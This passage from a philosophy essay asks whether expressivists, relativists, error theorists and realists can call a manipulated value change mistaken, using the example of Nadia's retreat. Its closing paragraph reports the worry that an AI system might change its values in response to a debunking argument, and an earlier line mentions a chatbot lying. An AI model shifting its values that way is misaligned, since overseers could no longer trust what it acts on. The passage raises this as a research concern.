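This reply depends on the idea that people can be more or less confident of a moral judgment. Ridge acknowledges that it is hard for expressivists to explain what such confidence is if a moral judgment isn't an ordinary belief, but he assumes they can.

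Bex-Priestley (2018), in *Error and the Limits of Quasi-Realism*, accepts Ridge's distinction but thinks a version of the problem survives. An expressivist who isn't certain that any of her judgments is stable can still ask what would follow if one were. According to Bex-Priestley, she has to accept that if her judgment is stable, it is true, because she can't coherently think of it as both stable and false. A realist can reject this conditional. So expressivists can't say everything that realists say, and Egan was right about the guarantee.

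An expressivist could respond to this result in three ways. She could hope that nobody is stably mistaken, because even Caligula would change his mind after enough changes that he himself welcomed. She could say that Caligula's stable judgments are true for him. Or she could accept that she has a guarantee against stable error that he lacks. Bex-Priestley chooses the last, since he can't believe that Caligula is right about torture. He denies that this makes him arrogant, because he accepts that any of his moral opinions may be false and that many people are better than he is at thinking about ethics. He only has to believe that his errors could be corrected by changes he would welcome.

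Lenman (2014), in *Gibbardian Humility*, treats smugness as a vice in how people conduct moral disagreements, opposite to a cowardly lack of confidence. On his view, nobody should demand that the other person be more open to changing her mind than he is himself. An expressivist can follow this rule and so avoid any unfair difference between herself and others where it matters. Lenman also quotes Allan Gibbard's remark that people who give in to every moral demand open themselves to manipulation, so some firmness is a virtue too.

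Critics of the retreat can use his rule as a test. If the hosts expect Nadia to reconsider everything she believes but would never reconsider anything themselves, they break the rule, whether they are promoting pity for animals or contempt for such pity. But the rule doesn't explain how Nadia could be stably mistaken. Lenman doubts that expressivists need to explain this. He imagines rational aliens in a distant galaxy who have horrible values and whom no argument could reach. He would call them very different, not wrong, because moral judgment is for working out how to live with one another. He thinks human disagreements seldom go this deep, because people share so many values.

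### Condemning the values one would come to hold

The guarantee Egan describes covers only a person's present judgments. Bex-Priestley says he has to check his past and future selves, as he would a stranger, to make sure they aren't like Caligula. So an expressivist can make sense of the fear of corruption. In the mirror case, where Nadia cares about animals before she leaves for the retreat, she can think, "They might make me indifferent to cruelty, and I would then be wrong and never find out." She is applying her present standards to a later self who no longer holds them.

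When she comes home, she can say the same about the person who left. She now regards her old pity as a weakness, and she may shudder to think that she could have kept it all her life. Expressivism allows each Nadia to call the other mistaken, and requires each to think that her own stable judgments are true. Bex-Priestley regards this requirement as an advantage because it protects people from radical doubt about morality. But it would protect a corrupted person, or an expressivist Caligula, from doubt just as well.

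This symmetry does not defeat the expressivist's standard, because she does not claim that anyone could apply it, whatever their values. The same symmetry can also arise on questions that plainly have a true answer. A historian who has abandoned a theory about the fall of Rome thinks her younger self was mistaken, and her younger self would have thought the same of her, but nobody infers that neither is right. The symmetry shows only that Nadia's ability to condemn her other self is no evidence that she is right to do so.

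The historian can return to the documents, but the two Nadias may have nothing comparable to consult. They can usually turn instead to the part of their outlook that the retreat did not change. If both value being rested and well informed, both have reason to see whether the new indifference lasts once Nadia has slept and heard the other side. They lose this common ground if the hosts have also changed what she counts as an improvement, for example by convincing her that exhaustion makes the mind clear.

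Someone may still have to act before the two can agree. Suppose that before she leaves, Nadia asks her brother to talk her round if she comes back indifferent to animals. She comes back indifferent and tells him to leave her alone. He has to decide what to do using his own values, including his views about animals, promises and respecting what people want now. That doesn't make his decision arbitrary, since he can give reasons for it and change his mind if Nadia answers them. But people who disagree with him about animals needn't accept his view that her new value is mistaken.

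He must also keep that view separate from the charge that the hosts exploited her. If Nadia had become indifferent after a fair and unhurried argument, he could think she was wrong without thinking anyone had exploited her. An expressivist who says the hosts exploited Nadia therefore disapproves of how they changed her, and not only of what she now values.

### What relativism leaves of the charge

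Relativists would say that Nadia before the retreat and Nadia after it may both be right. Lenman illustrates this with a dispute over whether it is wrong to open a boiled egg at the big end. If "wrong" means wrong by the speaker's own standards, the person who calls it wrong and the person who denies it can both be saying something true. But then they aren't contradicting each other, and it is unclear what they were arguing about. The two Nadias would likewise only seem to disagree.

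The American philosopher Gilbert Harman defended a more social version in "Moral Relativism Defended" (1975). He held that saying someone morally ought to do something presupposes an implicit agreement, in which that person and others share certain intentions and each understands that the rest share them too. One of his examples is a contented employee of Murder, Incorporated, who was raised to despise everyone outside the organisation. Harman thought it would be a misuse of language to say that this man ought not to kill his victim, although people can call him an enemy and try to stop him.

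On this view, whether Nadia's hosts ought to have let her sleep depends on whether they are parties to an agreement that forbids such methods. Most people probably are, since nearly everyone wants protection from being tricked or worn down. If the hosts are too, even their defenders can accept the charge. A group with no such agreement would escape the charge. So would a government whose propaganda changed the agreement, because citizens who judged by the new one would find nothing wrong with the propaganda. Someone who still held to the old agreement could object, but only on behalf of those who shared it.

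### What error theory leaves of the charge

In a passage that Mahon quotes, the error theorist J. L. Mackie argued that an objectively good end would have "to-be-pursuedness somehow built into it", which would make it utterly unlike anything else in the universe. If he was right and all moral claims are false, then Nadia's friend's argument led her to a falsehood, and a sleepless retreat would have led her to a truth if it had convinced her that nothing is right or wrong.

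Error theorists can still object to some methods by saying that a chatbot lied about pigs, or that the hosts used methods on Nadia that she had never wanted anyone to use on her, since these are claims about facts and about her desires. They can also dislike the hosts and try to close the retreat. But on their theory, it can't be true that the hosts wronged her. Error theorists who reject only moral claims can still distinguish good grounds for a factual belief from bad ones, but those who reject reasons of every kind cannot.

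### Manipulation into a true value

Moral realists can say much more simply that a new value is mistaken. If animals' suffering matters and the mirror retreat taught Nadia that it doesn't, she is wrong, even if nothing could persuade her of this. A realist can also think without contradiction that she may be stably mistaken herself. That makes her humbler than Bex-Priestley's expressivist, but she can't dismiss, as he can, the worry that Caligula is right and she is the one beyond correction.

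Realism alone doesn't show what was wrong with the original retreat, which taught Nadia to care about animals. Dale and Saad adapt an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce, in which a man who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia discovers that a pill made him believe it. The belief may still be true, and one species of baobab does grow wild there. But the man no longer has any justification for it, because the pill would have given him the belief whether or not it was true.

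A realist can say the same about the retreat. Even if Nadia now correctly believes that eating meat is wrong, her hosts gave her no good grounds for believing it. The realist then has to give up the premise that an exploit always induces error, and can instead say that an exploit produces a belief by a process that doesn't depend on whether the belief is true. Critics can then object to the original retreat and the mirror retreat for the same reason, though only one led Nadia to a falsehood.

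Applying this idea to basic values takes some care. We can ask whether the pill would have worked if baobabs had never reached Australia. But many realists think basic moral truths could not have been different, so it makes little sense to ask whether the retreat would have worked if animals' suffering hadn't mattered. We can still ask whether the retreat would have worked just as well for the opposite view, and realism explains why that test matters. If the same week would have taught Nadia either view, however poor the reasons for it, she came to hold the true one by luck.

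The man who took the pill can look up baobabs in a botany book, which the pill hasn't altered. Nadia can return to her friend's argument about the dog and the pig, and if it convinces her when she is rested, she has grounds she lacked before. But she will judge the argument partly by the concern for pigs she acquired at the retreat. To be more confident of the result, she could try the argument on people who have never been to the retreat.

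### Whether anyone has access to the moral facts

For a realist, the difference between the friend and the retreat depends on people having some reliable way to find out what is right. Moore thought they detect it by intuition. Mahon reports MacIntyre's objection that if intuition never errs, it is hard to see why people disagree about morality, and if it does err, Moore's own intuitions may be wrong. Sharon Street raised a more general difficulty in 2006, which Lenman summarises as a dilemma:

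1. Natural selection has had a massive influence on people's tendencies to value some things and not others.
2. Either this influence tended to lead people towards moral truths that are independent of their attitudes, or it didn't.
3. Science gives no support to the claim that it did. Creatures that cared for their young left more descendants, whether or not caring for them was truly good.
4. If it didn't, people have no reason to think that their values match the moral truth, which could be almost anything.

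Street concluded that moral truths depend on people's attitudes, and adopted the constructivism that implies Caligula has reason to torture. The dilemma also threatens the realist's complaint about exploits. If natural selection gave people their values regardless of the truth, it is no better a source of values than the pill. Nadia's affection for her dog then has no better standing than what she learned at the retreat, and an argument that starts from this affection has the same fault.

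Realists can resist such debunking arguments. According to Dale and Saad, some philosophers object that these arguments would also discredit too many of people's other beliefs. A realist can also say that people have gone on reasoning about their values, and that this reasoning can correct the values natural selection gave them. Street would ask, though, what they reason from if not their evolved values.

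Street has argued that quasi-realists face the same dilemma, because they too say that cruelty would be wrong whatever anyone felt about it. Gibbard replied that they need to imitate only a "tempered" realism, which has standards for when to trust a moral judgment but doesn't treat such judgments as readings of separate facts. Lenman agrees, and says that people shaped morality rather than the reverse. This view escapes the dilemma, but its holders must accept that no further fact decides between two Nadias who share no standards.

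Debunking arguments that target only some values may be more useful for judging particular changes. Dale and Saad cite François Jaquet, who tries to discredit values that stem from people's tendency to favour their own species. If he is right, Nadia's earlier ease about eating pigs needed more defence than the concern that replaced it. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution discredits selfish values but not impartial concern for everyone's good. Their argument would give Nadia's new concern some support independent of the retreat, provided the concern is impartial and not just a response to appealing animals.

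Dale and Saad apply these arguments to the problem of ensuring that powerful AI systems act on appropriate values, since a system that faithfully served human preferences would also serve any that natural selection had distorted. They add that even unsound debunking arguments matter, because an AI system might change its values in response to one.
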